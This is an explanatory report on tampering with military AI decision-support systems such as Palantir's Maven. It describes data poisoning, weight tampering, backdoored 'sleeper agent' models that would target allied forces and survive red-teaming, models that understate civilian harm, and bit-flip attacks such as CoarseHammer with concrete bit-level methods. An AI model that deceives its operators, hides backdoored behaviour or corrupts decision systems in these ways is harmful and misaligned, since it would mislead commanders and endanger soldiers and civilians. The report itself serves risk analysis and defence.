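# Tampering with military AI decision systems: altered parameters, corrupted data and failures that users do not see

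## Military AI decision systems and the parts an adversary can alter

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and gives commanders or analysts assessments, ranked targets or options, while a person formally decides. Such systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees. With machine learning, developers now train models on large volumes of data instead of writing rules by hand, which makes tampering harder to spot. An engineer can read a written rule and see that someone has changed it, but a trained model's behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at one of them whether it is right.

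A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so an adversary who changes the right ones changes the system's advice. Parameter tampering means changing them deliberately, on disk or in a computer's memory. An adversary can instead corrupt the data, before or after training. The common worry is silent failure, in which the system keeps producing normal-looking outputs and raises no alarm. Specialists disagree about how serious this is. Much of the disagreement is about how small a change does damage, whether an enemy could get the access needed to make it, which technical checks would reveal it, and whether operators would notice.

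### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It brings satellite intelligence, readiness reports from friendly units, social media posts and other data into one interface, whereas the similarly named NGA Maven is a tool for analysing imagery (Breaking Defense, 2025). From here on, "Maven" refers to the Maven Smart System.

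*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that define an AI decision support system. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to older systems such as the computers that direct artillery. No single model does all this. According to Wood and colleagues, vision models recognise tanks or aircraft in sensor feeds, and large language models draft briefings and reports. An adversary who alters one model therefore corrupts one kind of output and everything that depends on it.

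The US military now depends heavily on Maven. Its user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day, though the figure doesn't show how many of those targets a model proposed first. The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Consolidation makes staff work easier, but it probably also leaves fewer independent systems whose disagreement with Maven could alert someone to a fault.

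Fewer people also look at the information used to choose targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

### One target nomination, from satellite to approval

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands at the edge of a wood. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, described in 2023 how the corps would handle such a target. A satellite takes a photograph or a radar image. A computer-vision model, which picks out objects in images, marks one patch as a probable launcher. Palantir's Maven system then shows the detection to the whole staff as a live map layer. In Palantir's public demonstrations, yellow boxes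 mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

Next, an artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts vet the detection against documents that the commander approved beforehand: a list of the targets most worth striking, the standards a sighting must meet, and guidance on how to attack each kind of target. If the launcher passes, the detection joins a ranked queue in Maven's Target Workbench and then moves towards the Army's artillery command system. Probasco notes that the chain of command must approve the strike request, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Maven transfers target information and fire orders to artillery units "upon human approval".

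The basic sequence predates Maven's present form. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Newer systems add language models. Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system of this kind that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list. Each entry has a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks the system to generate strike options, which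 the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh.

Palantir says in the Reuters report that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. Both accounts of the path support this, but the people in the path can only reject what reaches them. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a barn can look at the image and dismiss it. If the model misses a launcher, no box appears for the analyst to check, and the commander gets a list that omits the launcher. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related point that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it.

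### Training, parameters, inference and updates

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A model multiplies those numbers by its parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer.

The parameters get their values in training. Developers feed the model a labelled example, measure how far its answer is from the label, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this many times, then save the parameters to a file. Tom's Hardware reports that Maven's vision models were trained on millions of labelled images. Running the finished model on new data is called inference. During inference, the parameters normally stay fixed and only the input varies. An update replaces the file, usually after more training.

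The last step of inference helps explain silent failure. Many models use a formula called softmax to turn their scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the outputs always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. In an invented example, a model has three possible answers, and an image yields two intermediate values, 2 and 1. The model calculates its score for "no vehicle" by multiplying the 2 by a parameter of −0.5 and the 1 by a parameter of 1.5, then adding the results to get 0.5. If an adversary changes only the −0.5 parameter, to 4, the score for "no vehicle" rises to 9.5.

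| Answer | Score, intact | Probability, intact | Score, altered | Probability, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 92.6% | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 4.6% | 1.0 | 0.02% |
| No vehicle | 0.5 | 2.8% | 9.5 | 99.6% |

The altered model returns an answer in the same form as before, with higher confidence. The formula does not check whether the parameters are the ones the developers saved. Real models have far more parameters than this one, and many changes to a single parameter have no visible effect. The example shows only that a model can run with wrong parameters without producing an error message. Extreme changes sometimes do produce one, because the arithmetic overflows and the software has no valid number to return.

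Fielded models also keep changing. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production for Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps, involving at least 21 private companies and perhaps as many as 70. According to the Field Artillery Association article, analysts also help refine the corps's vision models by accepting or rejecting detections. These exchanges are useful, but any of them could introduce errors or tampering.

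### Where an adversary could interfere

An adversary's earliest chance to tamper with a system is through its training data. If the adversary slips in false examples or switches labels, the developers' own training produces bad parameters. Here, data poisoning means only this corruption of data from which a model learns. INSS (2026), the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies, also applies the term to manipulation of ready-made models that others build upon and of the document stores from which AI systems retrieve information. INSS stresses that users may never see the manipulated material and encounter only its effects, later, in a model's output or a decision-support workflow.

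After training, a model's parameters are stored in a file that passes from a supplier to an integrator and then to a military network. Using a commercial model such as Claude lengthens this supply chain, since its developer trains it outside the Pentagon. Someone with access to the file at any point could edit or replace it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are particularly worried about models that behave normally in testing but turn against their operators' intent when a specific condition arises.

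To run a model, the computer copies its parameters from disk into memory and uses that copy. An intact file on disk therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is running with the correct parameters. Researchers at Eclypsium, a hardware security firm, changed the weights of a model running on an Nvidia platform, as CNN reported in Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The researchers say the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. They needed access to one of two auxiliary chips that help run or manage servers, and certain security settings had to be off.

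An adversary can alter live inputs without access to the computer. The attack catalogue of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists levels of access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where sensors collect its data. Someone who parks a decoy in a field has that physical access. Open sources give adversaries more opportunities to alter inputs. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, observe that decision support systems generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information. Much of that information comes from people the armed forces don't control.

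The last part is the display, where ordinary software turns the model's output into boxes, colours and a sorted queue. An adversary who altered that software could move a no-strike outline or hide an entry while the model itself worked correctly and passed every test. This is ordinary hacking, and the defence against it is conventional computer security.

The five places differ in how long the damage lasts and whether comparing the model with its approved copy would expose it.

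| Place | What the adversary changes | How long the effect lasts | Does the model still match its approved copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or labels | Potentially through every version trained on them | Yes; the approved copy carries the fault |
| Model file | Saved parameters | Until a clean file replaces it | No, unless the change came before approval |
| Memory | The working copy of the parameters | Usually until the machine reloads the file | On disk yes, in memory no |
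| Live inputs | What sensors and feeds report | As long as the deception continues | Yes |
| Display | Boxes, labels, order of the queue | Until someone restores the software | Yes |

### Three kinds of failure

Collapse is a sudden fall in accuracy to about the level of guessing on nearly all inputs. A model that sorts vehicles into ten equally common classes would then be right about one time in ten. Collapse is the most drastic failure and the easiest to catch, because anyone who checks the image can see that the boxes are around empty fields. But it is harder to notice if the model outputs "no vehicle" for every input, because the map then looks the same as a map of empty country. A language model with badly damaged parameters, by contrast, may produce gibberish, which any reader would notice.

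A moderate loss of accuracy is hard to tell from ordinary variation in a small sample. Suppose a sound model gets 10% of its detections wrong, tampering raises this to 20%, and an analyst reviews 20 detections in a shift. She should expect two errors from the sound model and four from the altered one. But the sound model would make four or more errors in about 13 of every 100 shifts, so one bad shift is weak evidence of tampering. Over 1,000 detections, the difference would be unmistakable, at roughly 100 errors against 200, but only if someone knew the true answer in each case and counted the errors.

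The third kind of failure occurs only on inputs the adversary chooses. An adversary may install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain pattern painted on a roof. The model performs as well as before on all other inputs, so its accuracy figures stay good. A National Academies study of how the US Air Force should test AI calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. For attacks that degrade performance overall, the study recommends systems that monitor the AI components while they run. A monitor that tracks average accuracy can catch the first two kinds of failure but still miss a backdoor.

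### Telling tampering from ordinary trouble

Models also fail without enemy interference. Ordinary errors are the mistakes that an intact model makes in conditions like those of its training and testing. Snow, haze or a new type of vehicle can cause further failures by making the inputs unlike the training data, even though the parameters haven't changed. Memory faults can also alter parameters by accident. Tampering is intentional, but the model's output doesn't show whether someone intended a failure.

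Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. They consulted the developers, who improved its performance across weather conditions. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. These reports are encouraging because they show that practised users with engineers close by catch some general degradation. But they cover only losses that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many went unnoticed.

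The same episode shows how a staff could misread an attack. If accuracy drops during a week of bad weather, they may well blame the weather and retrain the model. If someone had altered the model file, retraining might happen to remove the damage, and no one would learn of the intrusion. If the attacker had instead corrupted the training data, retraining on the same data could build the fault in again.

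### The public record

There is no publicly confirmed case of an adversary altering the parameters of a fielded military model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support systems need far more scrutiny, but they say the technical failures they list were observed in experimental settings. The Eclypsium work was a demonstration by researchers. No one has suggested that tampering was involved in the best-known recent error, the false AI-assisted intelligence report that almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

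The lack of recorded attacks is not reassuring, because armed forces may be unable to detect them reliably and have good reason to keep any they find secret. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have warned that there was no way to assess deployed military AI for its vulnerability to cyber attack, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*. However, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that academic work on manipulating models often does not reflect operational conditions, and that its attacks may fail in real-world situations. The record is probably empty partly because these attacks are hard to carry out and partly because few people are in a position to see one, but the record itself can't show how much each explanation matters.

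## Three views of how serious the danger is

Specialists have no confirmed attack to study, so they have to reason from how AI systems fail and what an enemy could plausibly do to them. They have reached three broad positions. The novelty view is that AI fails in ways unlike conventional software, so safeguards designed for software miss the failures. The continuity view is that AI's weaknesses are already familiar from computer security, and disciplined security can manage them even though the consequences are more serious. The feasibility view is that attacks on the model itself are hard to carry out in war, so simpler deception and human error matter more. Few people who hold one of these views would reject the other two outright.

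### AI fails in new ways

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support systems built on the most advanced models could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". An organisation protects conventional software by keeping intruders out, checking that each machine runs the approved version, testing that version against a written specification, and repairing the faulty lines of code when something goes wrong.

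Each of these steps is weaker for a trained model. If the training data was poisoned, the approved version is already corrupted, and there may be no intruder on the network to find. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a rocket launcher looks like from the air, so testers can only try examples, and when the model gets one wrong, engineers have no faulty line of code to repair.

The memo's most worrying example is a model with a backdoor (a "sleeper agent") that might target allied forces when its trigger appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If that also holds for military systems, a good test result would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

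Their list also includes failures that can occur without an enemy's interference. A model might learn in training to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or to understate expected civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Reloading an untampered copy of the model would not fix such a failure, because that copy would have the same flaw.

The argument predates the current generation of models. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center pointed out that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car's AI mistake a stop sign for a green light. Physical objects could now be used for cyber attacks, and firewalls do not stop attacks of this kind. The report listed the military among the five areas most immediately exposed.

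*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, lists opacity, fragility in unfamiliar conditions and susceptibility to manipulation as ways in which AI models fail differently from rule-based systems. It adds that armed forces most want autonomy when decisions must be fast or communications are down, which is when a model's fragility is most dangerous. Operators are also most prone then to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. ARI is writing about autonomous weapons, but its point about haste applies fully to decision support. Its warning that no human is there to catch the error applies only partly, because in decision support a person still approves the strike.

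Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes large language models as prone to new kinds of failure and vulnerable to hacking. As its title suggests, it still treats these as risks the Pentagon can manage.

### Familiar weaknesses, graver consequences

Kunertova (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the continuity view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She argues that putting AI into military systems creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. An adversary who wants to poison a data set or steal a model's weights needs to know where the target is and have a way in, much like any other hacker.

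Militaries now depend more on computers. Once commanders rely on AI for their picture of the battlefield, interference with data or models can impair an alliance's ability to see, decide and act. Kunertova is particularly concerned about a crisis, when losing that picture also makes it harder to work out what happened and who is responsible, which raises the risk of misreading an opponent. She adds that if a unit cannot operate without its AI, a successful attack on that AI might warrant a harsher response than the usual exchange of cyber attacks.

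Much of her remedy is standard security practice. She says NATO should limit the number of people who can reach a model's base parameters, vet the data that enters decision support systems, and keep training periods separate from operational use so that staff can isolate poisoned data. It should also hold data-poisoning drills with its suppliers, and include ambiguous data and degraded sensors in exercises so that troops learn to question AI outputs without slowing down.

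Kunertova also wants rehearsed backup systems, on the assumption that outages will happen. These would help a great deal if an attack shut a system down, but less if the system failed without users noticing, because a backup communications link would transmit a corrupted target list just as it would a correct one. A backup could expose a corrupted model only if it reached its own answer from its own data.

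Her optimism depends on which of her scenarios for the next decade unfolds. In the one she considers most plausible, "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a resilient power supply can keep the problem manageable. In a less likely and more dangerous one, risks grow because armed forces train too little and apply security rules sloppily. The study is based on interviews, a closed workshop and scenario-building, so it offers informed judgement about these measures but does not test whether they work.

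Another argument for this view is that a system can be safe even if the model inside it is easy to fool. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the wider system and the organisation's procedures as an effective defence. For instance, a camera model that mistakenly detects launchers in empty fields will cause few wrong strikes if every strike also requires an independent radar detection. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* also recommends practical precautions that commanders can take when using these systems despite their limitations.

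Specialists have not settled how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle AI vulnerabilities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought experts together in July 2022 partly to discuss this question (CSET, 2023).

### Easier ways to deceive an army

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND, is the main study behind the feasibility view. It examined adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input calculated to make a model misread it. Researchers had published thousands of papers on such attacks, and the RAND team asked which of these attacks an enemy could use in practice.

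The team imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. People can look at only a small share of what the sensors collect, so AI screens all of it and analysts review what the AI finds. The enemy wants the AI to overlook the asset. The enemy could alter the images inside the American computers, but it would first have to break into the network, where it could launch more destructive attacks. The team therefore assumed the enemy would have to work from outside, with paint, reflectors or altered transmissions.

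An enemy attacking from outside faces several problems. Its attack works best if it knows the model's parameters and training data, which are hard to get. It cannot choose the height or angle from which an aircraft photographs the asset, and the team concluded that a painted pattern might have to be as big as a football field. A pattern that fools a camera does not fool a radar. Cruder methods are often cheaper and more effective. For example, plain static confused a voice-recognition model more than a sophisticated attack did.

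A successful attack may work only once, because US forces can usually retrain the model against it after they discover it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, when it mattered how quickly each side noticed that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and introduced a replacement. They expect software updates to take hours and new countermeasures days or weeks. They give no estimate for noticing the attack, which they say depends on luck, how often someone makes spot checks, or statistical alerts. This is a significant gap in their reassurance, and they acknowledge that attacks meant to hide objects are designed to go unnoticed.

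The study also dates from December 2022, before the public release of Claude, and includes a warning that the risk could change. It covers only attempts to hide things, leaving decoys for later work, and does not assess attacks delivered through computer networks, so parameter tampering falls outside its scope. It excludes network attacks on the grounds that an intruder who can alter a model may be able to disable the whole system. But staff will notice when a system goes down and switch to something else, whereas a quietly altered model might mislead them for months. An enemy preparing for war could well prefer that.

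Kunertova's more recent work supports the other half of the feasibility view, that people are the easier target. The experts she consulted judged humans the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. They were concerned about personalised phishing and other forms of manipulation, cognitive bias, and the loss of skills as people delegate more to machines. They thought an adversary would most likely blind the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spread misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms can recognise, damage undersea cables, or spy in suppliers' laboratories. None of these requires changing a parameter, though a spy in a supplier's laboratory might be able to change one.

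*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* supports this view only in part. It is cautious about academic attacks, but it also judges that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker already has access. A model that is hard to fool from outside may therefore still be easy to alter for an attacker who has that access.

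### Common ground

The sources disagree partly because they study different systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on systems that include the most advanced language models, while Zhang and colleagues tested models that classify images, radar returns and voices. Kunertova covers NATO's whole digital infrastructure, including cables and power supplies. One could consistently believe that sleeper agents are a new kind of failure, that tight access control would keep most of them out, and that most enemies would still find it easier to build a decoy.

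The recommendations overlap even more than the diagnoses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pilot a secure data centre for running and adjusting models, a largely conventional security measure. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting parameters and training data as a priority. Kunertova concedes that accidents in complex AI systems are hard to tell from foreign interference, and wants NATO to keep the ability to diagnose which has occurred. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, combines two of the views. It calls strong cyber defence the first line against many and probably most adversarial attacks, but also says testers should attack the AI component itself, because traditional cybersecurity testing isn't enough.

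Holders of all three views worry about the people using the system. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that tools that lighten a commander's mental load also encourage overreliance. The implication depends on the view. If models can fail in ways that technical safeguards miss, an analyst who trusts them too much removes the last protection, whereas if models are hard to attack, the analyst is a better target than the model.

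The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Supporters of the novelty view would spend additional money on research into detecting compromised models. Supporters of the continuity view would spend it on access controls, drills and backups, and supporters of the feasibility view would spend it on better sensors and on training people to be hard to fool.

### The questions that divide them

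**How small a change is enough?** If altering a few of a model's parameters can ruin it, or change its output in cases the attacker chooses, that gives some support to the novelty view. The support is limited because one wrong digit can also break ordinary software. It would be stronger if the model kept running after a tiny change and its answers still looked plausible. If an adversary has to alter a large share of the parameters, or needs detailed knowledge of the model to pick the right ones, that favors the feasibility view.

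**Who can tamper with the system?** If only an insider or an intruder deep in a military network can change the parameters, the continuity view is stronger, because keeping such people out is the normal work of computer security. The feasibility view is stronger if these people would also have easier ways to do as much damage. The novelty view is stronger if outsiders can corrupt a model through public data or a commercial supplier, without access to a military computer.

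**Do technical checks reveal tampering?** An integrity check tests whether a stored model is identical to an approved copy. Existing security methods carry over well to AI if these checks catch most tampering, but not if the dangerous changes happen before approval or affect only inputs that no tester thinks to try. The feasibility view also depends on detection, because an attack is limited to one use only if somebody discovers it.

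Alert users would shorten any attack, which would weaken the case for alarm. If users often miss errors, silent failure would be more dangerous, as the novelty view predicts. But people who accept a corrupted model's output would probably also accept an accidental error or fall for a decoy, so choosing between the views would require evidence on whether errors caused by tampering are harder to spot than those.

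Whether armed forces apply the checks matters most to the continuity view, which is reassuring only if they do. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation workforce and infrastructure to match its adoption of AI. If armed forces skip the checks, the danger could be serious even if Kunertova is right that the weaknesses are familiar.

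The danger depends on all these answers together, but some matter more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has a 10% chance of reaching a model's parameters in a given year, that its change then works 90% of the time, and that the checks and the users each miss half of the successful changes. The chance of undetected damage is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.25%. Better checks that miss only 5% would cut this to about 0.2%, and having no checks would raise it to 4.5%. Making the change work every time would raise it only to 2.5%. The size of the necessary change matters mainly because a smaller change can require less access. If one flipped bit is enough, an enemy who can disturb a computer's memory but cannot edit its files becomes a threat.

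The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent given what came before, but a capable adversary would try to make them dependent. For example, someone who can replace a model file may also be able to replace the approved copy used to check it.

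## How few altered numbers can break a working model

Changing one binary digit among billions can make a working model no more accurate than guessing, while a hundred random changes to another model may make no visible difference. The damage depends mainly on how the computer stores the parameters, which digits change, and whether an adversary chose them.

### How a computer stores a parameter

A computer stores each parameter as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. A bit flip changes one bit to the other value. Two common formats for parameters are the 16-bit floating-point number and the 8-bit integer, and a flip can do far more damage to the floating-point number.

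A floating-point number works like scientific notation, in which 4,200 is 4.2 × 10³, except that the computer uses powers of two. In the standard 16-bit version, one bit gives the sign, five bits give the exponent and ten bits give the fraction. The computer reads the five exponent bits as a whole number and subtracts 15 to get the exponent. For a parameter of 0.5, those bits are 01110, which is 14, so the exponent is −1 and the value is 2⁻¹, or 0.5. If the leftmost exponent bit flips, the five bits become 11110, which is 30, so the exponent becomes 15 and the parameter becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

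Some AI hardware uses a different 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. There the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Developers often quantise a finished model by converting its parameters to 8-bit integers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and make the model run faster. They choose a step size for each layer and store each parameter as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127. In the usual encoding, the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the code for 5 is 00000101. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 10000101, which is 5 − 128, or −123. With a step of 0.01, this flip changes the parameter from 0.05 to −1.23.

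That error is large for one parameter, but it is about the largest that a single flip can cause in an 8-bit code. A flip moves the code by at most 128 steps, so the new value stays within the range that the layer's parameters already cover. In a floating-point parameter, by contrast, a flipped exponent bit can produce a number thousands of times larger than any other in the model.

### One flip in a small network

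A model multiplies and adds numbers in many small units called neurons. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1.0 and 0.8, and its parameters are 0.5 and −0.4. Its output is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.4), or 0.18. The table shows what happens when one bit of the first parameter flips. The 8-bit rows assume a step of 0.01.

| Bit that flips | First parameter | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.18 |
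| 16-bit, lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.1805 |
| 16-bit, sign bit | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| 16-bit, top exponent bit | 32,768 | 32,767.68 |
| 8-bit, lowest bit | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 8-bit, top bit | −0.78 | −1.10 |

Suppose that a neuron in the next layer multiplies this output and those of 1,000 other neurons, each about 1, by 0.1 and adds the results. The 1,000 normal neurons contribute about 100 in total, while the faulty one contributes about 3,277. The same thing happens in every neuron that receives the faulty value, so after a few layers the final scores have little to do with the image. The model will often give the same answer to every image, with high confidence.

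The same flip can be almost harmless in another parameter. Many networks replace each negative output with zero before passing it on, a rule called ReLU. If the top exponent bit flips in the neuron's second parameter, −0.4 becomes about −26,200 and the neuron's sum falls to about −21,000. ReLU turns that sum into zero, so the next layer loses only one small signal.

A bit flip can also turn a parameter into infinity or an invalid result. The 16-bit format reserves the exponent 11111 for these values, and a parameter of exactly 1.0 is one flip away from that exponent. Such faults are more likely to cause an error message, so they are less useful to an adversary who wants to stay hidden.

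### From harmless accidents to chosen bits

Engineers long had good reason to think that trained models tolerate damage. Developers can delete many of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. One early study of memory faults found that an image classifier lost at most 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) recount that result in *Terminal Brain Damage* and examine how much damage the worst single flip could do. They studied 19 image classifiers, most of which stored parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. In the smallest models, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. In the larger models, they tested a sample of the possible flips. Typically, 40% to 50% of a model's parameters contained at least one bit that, when flipped alone, cut accuracy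 by more than a tenth. Most of the models also had a parameter in which a single flip could cut accuracy by more than 90%.

Almost all the damage came from flipping exponent bits, especially the top one, and only from flips of 0 to 1, which make a number larger. Positive parameters were more dangerous than negative ones because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative values through raised the share of dangerous parameters in a small digit-reading model from about 50% to 99%.

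These results are consistent with the belief that a single accident is usually harmless. Hong and colleagues estimated that flipping a randomly chosen bit in VGG16, a large classifier, had about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. But if each flip is independent, 100 random flips have nearly a three-in-four chance of including at least one that does serious damage.

Quantisation appeared to protect a digit-reading model against bit flips. When the same team converted the model to 8 bits, the share of parameters in which a single flipped bit could cause a serious fault fell from 49% to zero.

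Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that this protection fails against an adversary who chooses several bits together. They adapted the calculation that reduces a model's error during training to find bits whose flips would increase it. In an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-18, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits, out of about 93 million, cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes.

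Larger models were no safer. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18, but it took only 11 flips to break it. Using fewer bits for each parameter did not clearly help either. Where the flips occurred mattered more, at least in some designs. In a version of VGG16 trained to recognise ten kinds of object, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at about 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors introduced early grow as they pass through later layers.

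Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, then made such flips in the memory of real computers with Rowhammer, which disturbs bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory rows. Between 2 and 24 flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of 12 different model designs, for recognising images or speech, to the level of guessing. However, the attacker had to know the model's parameters and flip exactly the chosen bits, and Yao and colleagues found that extra flips reduced the damage. Such obstacles are part of the case for the feasibility view.

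### CoarseHammer

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that removes both conditions. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, meaning the types and sizes of its layers, and a bit flip anywhere in certain small groups of parameters is enough.

The attack works because developers keep a few small groups of numbers in a quantised model in a more precise format. Rounding these numbers would hurt accuracy. In image models, they include the biases, constants that neurons add to their sums whatever the input. In language models, they include the numbers that keep values at a steady size as they pass from layer to layer.

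When a bias is stored as a 32-bit integer, its step size is the parameters' step size multiplied by the inputs' step size. If both are 0.01, the bias moves in steps of 0.0001. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit parameter shifts it by 1.28 at most, but flipping the 25th bit of the bias shifts it by 2²⁴ steps, or about 1,678. In this example, flipping any of 18 of the bias's 32 bits would shift it further than any flip could shift an 8-bit parameter. The software caps the neuron's output at the largest value the next layer can accept, so a shift as large as 1,678 leaves the neuron stuck at that limit for every input. An attacker who flips a random bit in the bias therefore has a good chance of doing serious damage.

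Abumandour and colleagues measured this effect in six smaller models, five for images and one for spoken commands. A random bit flip in a typical group of biases caused an average squared change in the model's output scores 65 to 12,000 times larger than a flip in a typical group of 8-bit parameters. Random flips had seemed harmless because most land in the 8-bit groups, which hold 90.3% to 99.8% of these models' bits.

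The team then attacked these six models and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A run succeeded if the model became no more accurate than one that always gives the most common answer. At least 89.8% of runs succeeded on each of the six smaller models with up to 32 flips, and at least 81.5% succeeded on each language model with up to 64. Among successful runs, the median number of flips was at most 24 for every model and only two to four for several of the smaller ones. These medians exclude failed runs, so they make the attack look slightly more effective than it was.

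For comparison, flipping up to 64 bits chosen at random from all the bits barely changed the median accuracy of five of the smaller models. The exception was the speech model, which keeps nearly a tenth of its bits in the precise format. Random flips reduced its accuracy to chance level in a third of the runs.

Those experiments assumed that every intended flip succeeds. The team also attacked models on a desktop computer with current software and the usual protection against Rowhammer. The median attack reduced all four language models to 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing, and cut ResNet-50 from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attacker's program had to run on the same machine as the model, and the tests did not measure how likely that is on a military network.

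Further training did not stop the attack. The researchers trained the six smaller models for another 50 passes through the data, flipping up to four bits before each pass. Four of the models collapsed in every run, ResNet-18 in 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%. Training had changed up to 40% of the 8-bit parameters, which would make a precomputed list of target bits unreliable, but CoarseHammer does not use one. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, training repaired part of the damage between attacks. Because the flips continued throughout, it is unclear how much damage from a single attack would survive later training.

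The team tested two defences on the smaller models. One, called Ranger, cuts off any value outside the range that a layer produces in normal use. It left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six models, because 8-bit software already cuts values off at nearly the same limits. A stricter version, with separate limits for each part of a layer, reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five models, the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time.

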